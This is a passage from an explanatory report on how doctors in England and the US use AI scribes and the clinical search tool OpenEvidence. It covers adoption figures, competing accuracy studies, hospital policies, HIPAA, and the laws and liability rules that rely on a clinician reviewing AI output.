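NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, promoted ambient scribes to doctors in April 2025 and set minimum national standards for them. According to Sky News (2025), its national chief clinical information officer warned in a letter on 9 June that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and put clinical safety and data protection at risk. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that NHS organisations had to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet the standards.

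Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* quotes a passage from the letter saying that some of these products were in use as free trials, which helps to explain how they came into use. A free trial needs no budget or tender, so a clinic can start one without going through procurement, where a health system would usually begin its review. The quoted parts of the letter don't include the number of clinicians using the products.

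Before using a scribe, an NHS organisation has to assess its risks to patients and to their data. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for a safety case, a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring. Patients don't have to give explicit consent when a clinician uses a scribe for their care, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), but the organisation must be open about it, which isn't possible if it doesn't know its doctors are using one.

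NHS England also requires any scribe that summarises consultations to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, according to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs. This is stricter than the general position in Britain, where scribes typically don't count as medical devices, according to Preston and colleagues. But Class I is the lowest risk category, and manufacturers certify these products themselves, so a scribe can be registered without anyone independent having counted the errors in its notes. A doctor using a compliant scribe still has to check the notes.

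The letter was about scribes, which record consultations. A GP who types her own notes into ChatGPT and asks for a referral letter isn't using a scribe. In the January survey, four times as many GPs had named ChatGPT as had named the scribe Heidi Health.

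## OpenEvidence on American doctors' phones and the hospitals' responses

Many American doctors use OpenEvidence, an AI search engine built for clinicians. Doctors in Timișoara and in British general practice who used generative AI mostly chose ChatGPT, which is open to anyone. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

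### How a doctor starts using it

A doctor types a question in ordinary language on OpenEvidence's website or phone app. The software searches medical journals, guidelines and clinical databases, and a language model summarises the results with links to the sources. OpenEvidence lists agreements with publishers including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports that some doctors also use it to write discharge notes.

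To sign up, a doctor needs a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. The main product is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The hospital doesn't have to sign a contract, budget for it or connect it to its EHR, so nothing prompts a review. The same was true of the free trials of scribes in England.

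OpenEvidence expects $400 million to $500 million from advertisers this year, according to Avvenire. That is roughly $570 to $710 for each clinician who used it in June. Avvenire also says that nobody claims the advertisers choose the treatments. But if Mr Hale's doctor asks what to try instead of a statin, the makers of the alternatives have an obvious reason to want her attention then.

### Where the 65 per cent comes from

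The widely repeated figure that 65 per cent of US doctors use OpenEvidence comes from the company, which gave it to NBC News as the figure for April 2026. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* quotes the NBC report. The company put the total at about 650,000 physicians and nearly 27 million clinical encounters. Others sometimes repeat the 65 per cent figure without saying that it came from OpenEvidence. Jan Beger, for example, states it as fact in *The Adoption Problem Is Solved*, a newsletter for healthcare leaders.

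In a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries from January 2024 to June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. The queries came from 952,008 clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians. In June 2026, 703,265 clinicians were active, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

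The study counted fewer physicians in two and a half years than the company claimed for a single month. If physicians made up the same share of June's active users as of all users, about 411,000 physicians used OpenEvidence that month. That would be 41 per cent of the roughly one million US physicians implied by the company's figures. The true share could be higher if physicians are more likely than other users to remain active, but on the study's count it can't exceed 56 per cent. The company may be counting people the researchers left out, such as users whose profession they couldn't confirm.

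The study isn't fully independent either. OpenEvidence didn't fund it, but the company supplied the data and employs three of the researchers. Even by the lower estimate, though, hundreds of thousands of American physicians use the tool every month. Active users asked an average of 39.5 questions each in June, up from 18 in January 2024.

### What a doctor has to check

Suppose OpenEvidence recommends a drug for a patient who can't tolerate statins and cites a trial as evidence that the drug prevents heart attacks. The trial may not support that claim. For example, the drug may have lowered cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. The doctor can discover this by opening the link and reading the results. The trial may also be small, badly designed or out of date, which takes more skill to recognise.

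A sound trial may still not apply to Mr Hale. If it enrolled only people who had already had a heart attack, its results may not hold for a man who hasn't had one. The answer may also leave out a second trial that found no benefit. Its links, like those in a summary of the medical record, lead only to the sources it cites, so she would have to search for the other trial herself.

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced a feature that grades the quality of the published evidence behind each answer. It uses GRADE, a standard method for judging how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. The grade should help a doctor spot a recommendation that rests on weak studies. But it doesn't show whether the answer describes the studies correctly, and a well-graded trial may still involve patients unlike hers.

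Many doctors probably don't open the links often. Most of the doctors NBC asked said they clicked through to the sources only when an answer was unexpected, according to the part of its report that SoylentNews reproduces. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves wrong answers unchecked when they match what the doctor expected. One emergency physician, however, reported usually opening the cited papers. NBC spoke to just over two dozen people, some of whom weren't doctors, so its interviews can't establish how common either habit is.

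Whether an answer seems unexpected also depends on how much the doctor already knows. About 70 per cent of surgeons' queries in the *JAMA* study were about non-surgical topics. The share of queries outside the doctor's own specialty ranged from 35 per cent among cancer and blood specialists to 88 per cent among emergency physicians, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The high figure for emergency physicians is less concerning because they treat problems from every specialty. But a surgeon asking about diabetes drugs is less likely than a diabetes specialist to be surprised by a wrong answer.

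Clinicians with less than ten years in practice also asked more questions, 43.4 a month compared with 29.9 for those with at least 20 years. They may have the most to learn from the tool, but with less experience they may also find it harder to tell when its answers are wrong.

It can also be hard to reconstruct an answer later. *OpenEvidence*, a product review that considers the tool's use in Canada, reports that the same question can produce different results on different days or from different accounts. When the reviewers repeated one in-depth query a month later, the response contained ten new references. A colleague investigating a bad prescription may therefore be unable to reproduce what the prescriber read, unless the prescriber saved it.

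At five minutes per answer, checking the sources for every answer would take a typical user about three hours and 20 minutes a month. Much of that time would have to come out of appointments, because doctors often ask questions while they are deciding what to do for a patient.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared OpenEvidence and a competing clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence answered 89.6 per cent correctly and Google's Gemini 97.4 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers to realistic health questions against criteria written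 by physicians, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT model 88.0 per cent.

The researchers then used 100 questions that physicians had asked a general-purpose model at work. Three clinicians scored each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general-purpose models again did better than the two clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results.

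Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in the physicians' own specialty. The physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45 per cent of comparisons, less accurate in 15 per cent, and about equal in the rest. They also rated OpenEvidence above the Gemini and Claude models.

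| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from users of a general-purpose model | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, matched to the topic |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers side by side |
| Who collected the ratings | The researchers | OpenEvidence |
| Better rated | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

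Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. This may be partly because doctors take different problems to each kind, and because companies can tune their products to the questions they receive. But both teams also used questions from HealthBench and still reached opposite results, so the way they judged the answers probably mattered too. Vishwanath and colleagues used AI models to score the HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians to choose between them.

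Both studies have drawn reasonable criticism. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers of the first pointed out that general-purpose models may have seen the exam and HealthBench questions during training. The researchers added the 100 real questions in response. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competitor. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

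In the second study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2 per cent completed the evaluation. The participants didn't know which system had written which answer, and those without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. Loyalty to the product alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference.

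The study's results on sources are less convincing. In the main analysis, physicians rated the quality of the answers' sources without seeing the citations, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this rating. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, they agreed only slightly more often than chance about which was easier to verify (kappa 0.09). The study therefore provides little evidence about whether doctors can check OpenEvidence's answers more easily than a chatbot's.

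A comparison also can't show how often the better tool is wrong. *Promise or Precaution*, a very small study, comes closer to measuring this. Eleven clinicians in six countries wrote the study and rated OpenEvidence's answers about ten common conditions themselves. They judged about 88 per cent of the 80 answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower marks for comprehensiveness.

Exame reports that OpenEvidence received more than 42 million queries in September 2026. If one answer in 1,000 contained an error serious enough to harm a patient, doctors would receive 42,000 such answers a month. That rate is invented. The number of errors that affected treatment would also depend on how often doctors missed them, which none of these studies measured. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves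 patients' outcomes.

### What the American surveys count

Doctors who use OpenEvidence may or may not have their hospital's approval. One hospital may have a contract with the company, another may forbid the app, and a third may never have considered it. The *JAMA* study counted users at all three kinds of hospital.

HealthLeaders' *Physician AI Adoption Surges, Forcing Health System Leaders to Shift* (2026) reports an American Medical Association figure that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practice, most commonly for help with documentation and summaries of medical research. This figure has the same limitation. It includes doctors who use only their hospital's approved scribe, so it can't show how many use tools without permission.

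In 2025, Wolters Kluwer asked healthcare workers directly about unapproved tools. About 40 per cent had encountered one at work and nearly 17 per cent had used one, according to TechTarget's *Managing shadow AI risks as healthcare embraces innovation*. Half of those who had used one wanted to work faster, and one in three said their organisation had no approved tool or the approved tool couldn't do what they needed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scaling clinical AI* (2026). The same page gives the share who had encountered an unapproved tool as 57 per cent, which may be the sum of 40 and 17.

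The survey included administrators as well as people who treat patients, so the 17 per cent isn't a measure of clinical use. It may also be too low, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. Some doctors may think of OpenEvidence as a reference work, like a textbook, rather than a tool that needs approval.

Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate Expert AI to health systems, so it benefits if they worry about the free tools that staff choose for themselves. Its figures could still be right, but hospitals should be wary of treating them as neutral estimates.

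In a second survey, conducted for the company in March 2026, the research firm Ipsos questioned 203 physicians and 152 nurses. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that only 27 per cent of these clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Among physicians the figure was 21 per cent, the same as the share of Timișoara respondents who knew of any guidance. Of the clinicians who knew of a policy, 51 per cent said it listed approved and unapproved tools, and 35 per cent knew of guidance on checking the accuracy of AI output. So only about 9 per cent of all the clinicians surveyed knew of a policy with such guidance.

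As in Timișoara, the question measures whether clinicians know of a policy, not whether one exists. But doctors can't follow rules they don't know about, and 48 per cent of the clinicians used generative AI every day.

### Patient details under HIPAA

A doctor can ask a general question about statins without revealing anything about a patient. If the doctor adds details that identify Mr Hale, the question contains protected health information under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records. HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any outside company before letting it handle such information on the hospital's behalf. The contract limits what the company may do with the information and requires the company to protect it and report breaches to the hospital.

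If Mr Hale's doctor pastes his discharge summary into an app that has no such agreement with her hospital, the hospital may have to notify him and the federal government, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

OpenEvidence says on its homepage that it is "HIPAA Compliant". This is a claim about how it protects data, and doesn't establish that a particular hospital has an agreement with the company. A doctor who owns her practice can make such an agreement for the practice, but an employed doctor usually has no authority to make one for her hospital, even if she accepts OpenEvidence's terms on her phone.

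She can avoid the problem by removing the details that identify him. HIPAA's simplest method requires her to leave out a list of identifiers, including names and exact dates such as the day of admission. "A 58-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion who stopped his statin because of leg pain" would normally be acceptable. Writing such a summary during a clinic takes discipline, and pasting the whole note is quicker.

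### How hospitals respond

A hospital can block unapproved tools on its network. Skip Sorrels, who works for the security company Claroty, told TechTarget that blocking can strengthen a hospital's other rules. Blocking should work reasonably well on hospital computers, where it would stop a doctor from pasting a discharge summary straight from the record into a chatbot. It doesn't affect phones on a mobile connection, so the doctor can still read the screen and type the details into her phone, and she now has a reason to hide it. A ban also rules out using the app to look up a drug dose, which involves no patient data.

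Other hospitals tolerate the app but restrict what doctors enter. Mint reports that MaineHealth advises its doctors not to put protected health information into OpenEvidence, which suggests that it accepts other uses. The advice costs almost nothing and, if doctors follow it, deals with the most obvious legal risk. But the hospital won't know what doctors asked or what the app told them, and doctors have to decide on their own how a general answer applies to the patient.

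Doctors seem to want answers that take the patient into account. OpenEvidence says that more than 60 per cent of queries at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles used information from the EHR six months after it launched there (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). A hospital that allows the app but forbids patient details is therefore asking many doctors to give up something they would find useful.

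Hospitals avoid that conflict by contracting with the company. NYU Langone Health did so after its clinicians had started using OpenEvidence on their own, according to Avvenire. The two organizations jointly announced that clinicians would be able to ask questions inside the EHR and receive answers that take the patient's record into account. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company began offering this kind of integration free to every US hospital in December 2026. Pennic adds that the offer includes a business associate agreement.

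The agreement covers privacy but not accuracy, and access to the record may add a source of error. If Mr Hale's problem list wrongly lists his brother's heart attack as his own, OpenEvidence could find excellent evidence for treating a man who has had one. A doctor could open every link, find genuine trials that support the advice, and still miss the error in the record.

An integration at least gives the hospital a chance to review the tool, which it didn't have when doctors downloaded the app themselves. The hospital could ask the company to keep a log of answers, as Duke does for Scout, and ask whether advertisements will appear beside them. It is tempting to skip those questions when the tool is free, particularly if most of the doctors already use it.

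Mass General Brigham in Boston has its own alternative, AI Zone, where employees can use any approved language model without data leaving the health system's network. Jane Moran, its chief information and digital officer, told TechTarget that letting staff freely use public AI tools was not an option. Every employee has to take a basic AI class, and the health system recommends that clinicians also earn an optional certificate.

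Mount Sinai gives staff secure access to Copilot and Gemini, and it announced in March 2026 that it would also put OpenEvidence in the EHR. TechTarget reports that the hospital publicises its approved tools through town halls, notices and a digital concierge that answers questions. It doesn't punish staff for using unapproved ones. Staff who don't fear punishment may be more willing to say which tools they use and why, which would help the hospital choose better ones.

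A general-purpose assistant may not replace OpenEvidence for every doctor. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If a hospital supplied only one, he would still have a reason to use the other on his own account.

### Whether unapproved use falls

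Hospital leaders often say that a good approved tool will draw staff away from unapproved ones. Lubell reports in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, said people will use an effective solution if the health system provides one. This is plausible, but he gave no figures. Moran and Mount Sinai's Girish Nadkarni also described their approaches without saying how much unapproved use there was before or after.

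Going by Wolters Kluwer's survey, the share of people using unapproved tools would fall from roughly 17 to 11 per cent if everyone who blamed the lack of a suitable approved tool stopped and nobody else did. It could fall further if the approved tool was also faster, since half of the users wanted speed. It would fall less if people's stated reasons don't really determine what they do.

The only before-and-after figures in these accounts come from Netskope, a security company. TechTarget reports its finding that adoption of AI tools managed by employers rose from 12 to 56 per cent in a year, while the share of users who switched between personal and work accounts rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The figures suggest that some people keep using their own account after their employer gives them another. They don't show that approved tools increase unapproved use, because people can switch between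 accounts only once they have both, and the share who used only a personal account may have fallen sharply.

A contract with OpenEvidence would reduce unapproved use on the day it took effect, because the hospital would have approved what its doctors were already doing. Privacy would improve if the doctors moved to the version the contract covers. But a doctor who opened the links only when an answer surprised her could keep doing so.

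To find out whether an approved tool changes behaviour, a health system could introduce it in some clinics several months before others and survey staff anonymously in both groups. The survey would need to cover phone use, which the hospital's network logs can miss, and how often staff check the sources. It would also need to name OpenEvidence, in case doctors don't think of it as AI.

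## Laws and professional rules that rely on the clinician's check

A doctor is responsible for the notes she signs and the replies she sends, whether the draft came from her hospital's scribe or an app on her own phone. Some laws and official guidance also depend on her review. In California, a clinic can omit the warning that AI wrote a message if a doctor has checked it. Federal rules exclude some kinds of software from medical device regulation partly because a doctor can check them. None of these rules specifies what share of errors she may miss.

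### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include instructions for reaching a person and a disclaimer that AI generated the message. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

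A message needs neither if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed this exemption among the bill's amendments. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the provider to open the patient's record, for example, or to look for missing advice. According to a commentary on LexBlog, the law doesn't directly regulate the content of the messages. The state's medical boards can act against doctors who break it.

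Many physicians in the MedStar simulation sent faulty drafts unedited. Real messages like these would qualify for the exemption if the physician had read them before sending. A parent whose child had ketoacidosis could then receive advice about stomach viruses with no sign that AI had written it. A disclaimer might prompt the parent to phone the clinic, although people who see the same disclaimer on every message may soon ignore it.

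The exemption is still defensible. The law is meant to ensure patients know when no clinician has read a message, and the exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each one. But a clinic can't easily prove that someone did, because the EHR records that a doctor sent a reply, not whether she read it. The draft from the trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues already ended with a line about a named person's review, so it would have indicated that the exemption applied before anyone had reviewed the message.

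### How Texas changed its wording

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the malpractice insurer TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*.

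The Texas Legislature began with a stricter rule about the review.

| Version | Uses covered | What the review had to do |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | Diagnostic or other purposes | Ensure the information was accurate for that patient before it entered the record |
| Later draft | Diagnostic purposes | Ensure the data were accurate and properly managed |
| As enacted | Diagnostic purposes | Follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |

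An amendment in the Texas House replaced the duty to ensure accuracy with a reference to the board's standards. The requirement now concerns how the practitioner carries out the review rather than its result.

Physicians at UC Davis reported a serious error in 5.3 per cent of AI-drafted notes. If a doctor signed 2,000 such notes a year and corrected nine in ten of those with a serious error, about 11 would still enter the record uncorrected. The first version of the Act, read strictly, would have put her in breach about 11 times a year even if she read every note. Under the final Act, a regulator can suspend a licence after three violations, and the state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent one. Combining those penalties with a duty that few doctors could meet would have been harsh.

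A doctor can comply with the Act and still miss an error in the AI-generated text. The Act doesn't specify what the doctor should compare the text with, and leaves the details of the review to the medical board's standards for records.

The Act's scope is also uncertain. Using a scribe to write down what Mr Hale and his doctor said may not count as a diagnostic use, but using one to propose an assessment and plan probably does. If his doctor asks OpenEvidence what to prescribe and it draws on his record, the answer looks like a treatment recommendation. But if nobody saves that answer, there may be no AI-created record for her to review, though she would still have to tell him that she had used AI.

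### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) when software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't binding, but it interprets a statute, the 21st Century Cures Act. Under that statute, the software has to meet four criteria:

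- It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

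Under the last criterion, a doctor's ability to check the software counts as a reason not to regulate it as a device. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and what information it needs. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient data for the doctor.

One of the FDA's examples, which would suit Mr Hale's doctor, is software that lists cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's cholesterol levels and demographic details in the EHR. Another is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up plans to help a doctor assemble discharge papers. Both can stay outside the device rules if the doctor can review the basis for their suggestions.

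The FDA describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the last criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical".

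That leaves out a common reason for poor checking, which is lack of time. Mr Hale can wait a week for a new cholesterol drug, so the decision isn't urgent, but his doctor may have only two minutes to make it. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA simply expects the user to have enough time and training. It says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but it sets no pass mark.

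The FDA says that a doctor can judge a recommendation better if she understands how the software applied its logic to her patient, which is difficult with a language model. OpenEvidence can link to the trials behind an answer, but the links don't show why the model gave one trial more weight than another. Joyce and colleagues note that many AI scribes fall outside the FDA's authority because they document care without recommending any, so this test doesn't apply to them.

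### NHS England's guidance

NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes says that organisations adopting them should ensure that users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it, and should train staff in their continuing responsibility to revise drafts. Like the American rules, the guidance doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

NHS England asks more of the organisation. It wants the organisation to audit clinical documentation regularly, and to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also suggests asking suppliers whether users can see and correct the transcript, and how long the product keeps the audio. Any audit for omissions would depend on the answers.

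The guidance also distinguishes products by how easily a person can check their output. Software that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device, partly because qualified users can easily verify the transcript. Software that also summarises the conversation, which requires selecting what to leave out, probably is a medical device.

NHS England's companion page for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, asks them to look up their organisation's policies before using a scribe.

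### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

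*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends adding set procedures for overriding the system and says oversight staff should evaluate each recommendation in its full clinical context. The Act itself goes further than the American rules by requiring that someone be able to switch the system off. But a doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss an error, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

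Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Many documentation tools may not be subject to these duties even then. Medical software generally counts as high-risk only if it is a device that needs an independent assessment before sale, or if it performs a listed sensitive task, such as emergency triage. The first category excludes scribes that aren't medical devices and those that their makers may certify without an outside assessor. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is more likely to be covered.

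### Liability for a signed draft

Suppose the scribe adds "start aspirin" to Mr Hale's note, his doctor signs it without noticing, and he takes the aspirin and has a serious bleed. To win a malpractice claim, he would generally have to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonable doctor and that this caused the bleed.

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider professionals responsible for the AI suggestions they confirm. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed suggestion could face a claim, as she could for misreading a test, and so could the hospital that employs her. This is an opinion about how courts will apply existing law. The article also describes an argument that doctors may one day be negligent for ignoring an accurate AI tool.

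His doctor would have a weak defence, because the instruction was in a note about her own patient and she could have checked it against what she had decided an hour before. She might cite the MedStar simulation as evidence that a reasonable doctor would have missed the error too. But the physicians in that simulation were reading replies about invented patients, and a court could decide that the usual standard of checking was too low.

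A dispute over an omission would be harder to resolve. If the note left out that Mr Hale had stopped his statin and the vendor had deleted the recording, neither side could easily prove what he had said. A hospital that deletes recordings quickly to protect privacy may also delete evidence that would settle a claim.

Other parties may share liability with the clinician. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper about diabetes care, says that healthcare organisations may be liable if they deploy untested tools, train staff poorly or fail to oversee AI-driven decisions, and that developers may be liable for a flawed system. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may face claims over AI products, particularly where they owe the patient a duty of care that they can't delegate. It advises them to set out the supplier's liability in the contract. Such a term can help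 a hospital recover money, but it doesn't protect a doctor if her regulator investigates her.

Some writers would leave the developer out of most of these claims. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* cites Abràmoff and colleagues, who argue that the clinician is at fault if she used the AI only for assistance. Nearly all tools that draft clinical text would count as assistance, because a clinician is supposed to check the drafts.

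In an older survey by Khullar and colleagues, 66.0 per cent of the American public and 57.3 per cent of physicians said physicians should be responsible for an error in care delivered with AI. Respondents could evidently name more than one party, since 43.8 per cent of physicians also named vendors and 29.2 per cent named healthcare organisations. The public was less likely to name either. The survey asked about AI in general, and people might judge a scribe's invented instruction differently from a missed diagnosis.

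### Toro-Tobon and Patil on the burden for doctors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that having a human in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It opens with an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst while examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

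Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. They say this approach rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians working at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

The thyroid case is less typical of drafted text. When a scribe invents an instruction to take aspirin, the doctor knows whether she gave it, and she can delete it without taking on new risk. An answer from OpenEvidence is closer to the thyroid case, because she may not know whether the answer or her own judgement is right. The point about time and attention applies to both tools.

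Doctors were responsible for their notes before scribes existed, and in the United States the makers of many documentation tools never had to prove to a regulator that their products were accurate, so it isn't quite right to say that responsibility moves. The best support for the argument that it does is the FDA's last criterion. If a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, and the software meets the other three criteria, the device rules don't apply to its developer, whether or not doctors actually review it.

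Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers made a related argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they say AI places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on physicians. Doctors have to avoid both relying on wrong advice and rejecting right advice, often without knowing how the software reached its answer. They cite evidence that people consistently see physicians as most liable when AI contributes to harm, ahead of hospitals, vendors and regulators. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?*, they predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault.

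Patil and her colleagues, who are writing mainly about tools that advise on decisions, predict that the pressure will cause burnout and further errors. The scribe trials offer some evidence against this, since doctors in Wisconsin and Los Angeles reported less exhaustion or burnout with a scribe than without one. But a doctor may be glad to stop typing notes and still dread having to decide whether a diagnostic tool is right.

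Proposals reported by Johns Hopkins Medicine call for hospitals to give doctors guidelines for judging AI advice, collect data on when it helps or fails, and offer practice in simulations. The proposals also include legal reform to clarify who is responsible when AI contributes to a bad outcome, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*.

Other critics doubt that the check does much. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises an article in which Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval.

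*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, makes a more radical objection. It argues that AI working alone may come to provide better care than doctors who use AI. *Medical Economics* quotes its claim that when AI is consistently better than people, it also does better than people and AI together. If so, requiring a doctor to review every decision could harm patients. One author runs an investment firm that backs AI companies. The essay is also about medical reasoning, whereas a doctor who corrects an AI scribe's note can add information the software never had.

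### Signing and knowing the patient

Defenders of the clinician's check can reply that signing has always meant taking responsibility. *AI governance in health care* (2026), a physician's essay on KevinMD, argues that responsibility and liability never transfer to software, and that a product which blurs this redistributes risk invisibly. Professional bodies take a similar position. The American College of Physicians says that AI should only support clinical decisions, according to the *JAMA* essay. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, includes clinician sign-off in its AI framework but also discusses the limits of that approach.

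The reply is right that someone must answer for the record. If neither the doctor nor the hospital did, Mr Hale would have to pursue a software company he had never dealt with. Doctors also sign work they didn't write. A senior physician who signs a resident's note takes responsibility for it, and nobody expects her to have repeated every examination.

A physician who signs a resident's note can ask him what he found, and she learns over time which residents need closer supervision. The resident was in the room and is also accountable for what he wrote. An AI scribe can't be held accountable for its draft, and the vendor can change the software overnight without telling her. Her signature used to confirm that she had written the note or knew who had. On an AI draft, it confirms only that she has checked the text, and it doesn't show how well she checked.

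Holding doctors responsible for AI-generated text may encourage them to read it more carefully, but it can't give them more time or a better memory. AHRQ notes a conflict, because clinicians may have to check AI outputs less carefully to get the promised relief from mental work.

The second part of the reply is that the clinician knows the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medial AI* (2026) says the clinician presumably knows both the patient and the health system, and can judge whether a tool suits them. The physicians in the MedStar simulation were answering invented patients, so the results may understate how well doctors check replies to people they know. A doctor who remembers Mr Hale's sore legs is more likely to notice a reply that tells him to restart the same statin.

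Knowing the patient helps a clinician check some texts more than others. A family doctor who has just seen Mr Hale knows what should be in his visit note. A colleague answering her messages while she is on holiday knows much less, as does a hospital doctor who first met him on the day of his discharge. Knowing Mr Hale also won't help the family doctor judge whether OpenEvidence has described a trial correctly. Even having the relevant information isn't always enough, since the physicians who missed the simulated ketoacidosis had its warning signs in front of them.

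The critics therefore have the better argument about whether the check is reliable, but the defenders have the better argument for keeping the doctor answerable. She can remain legally responsible without anyone assuming that she will catch most errors. NHS England comes closest to this in its guidance, which keeps the doctor's review but also includes a request that the organisation audit the notes.

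California could do something similar by limiting its exemption to clinics that measure how many errors their reviewers miss. A large health system could afford that. A small practice might find it cheaper to put the disclaimer on every AI-drafted reply, even those its doctors had read carefully. Its patients then couldn't tell which replies a doctor had read.

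## What it takes for a clinician's check to catch errors

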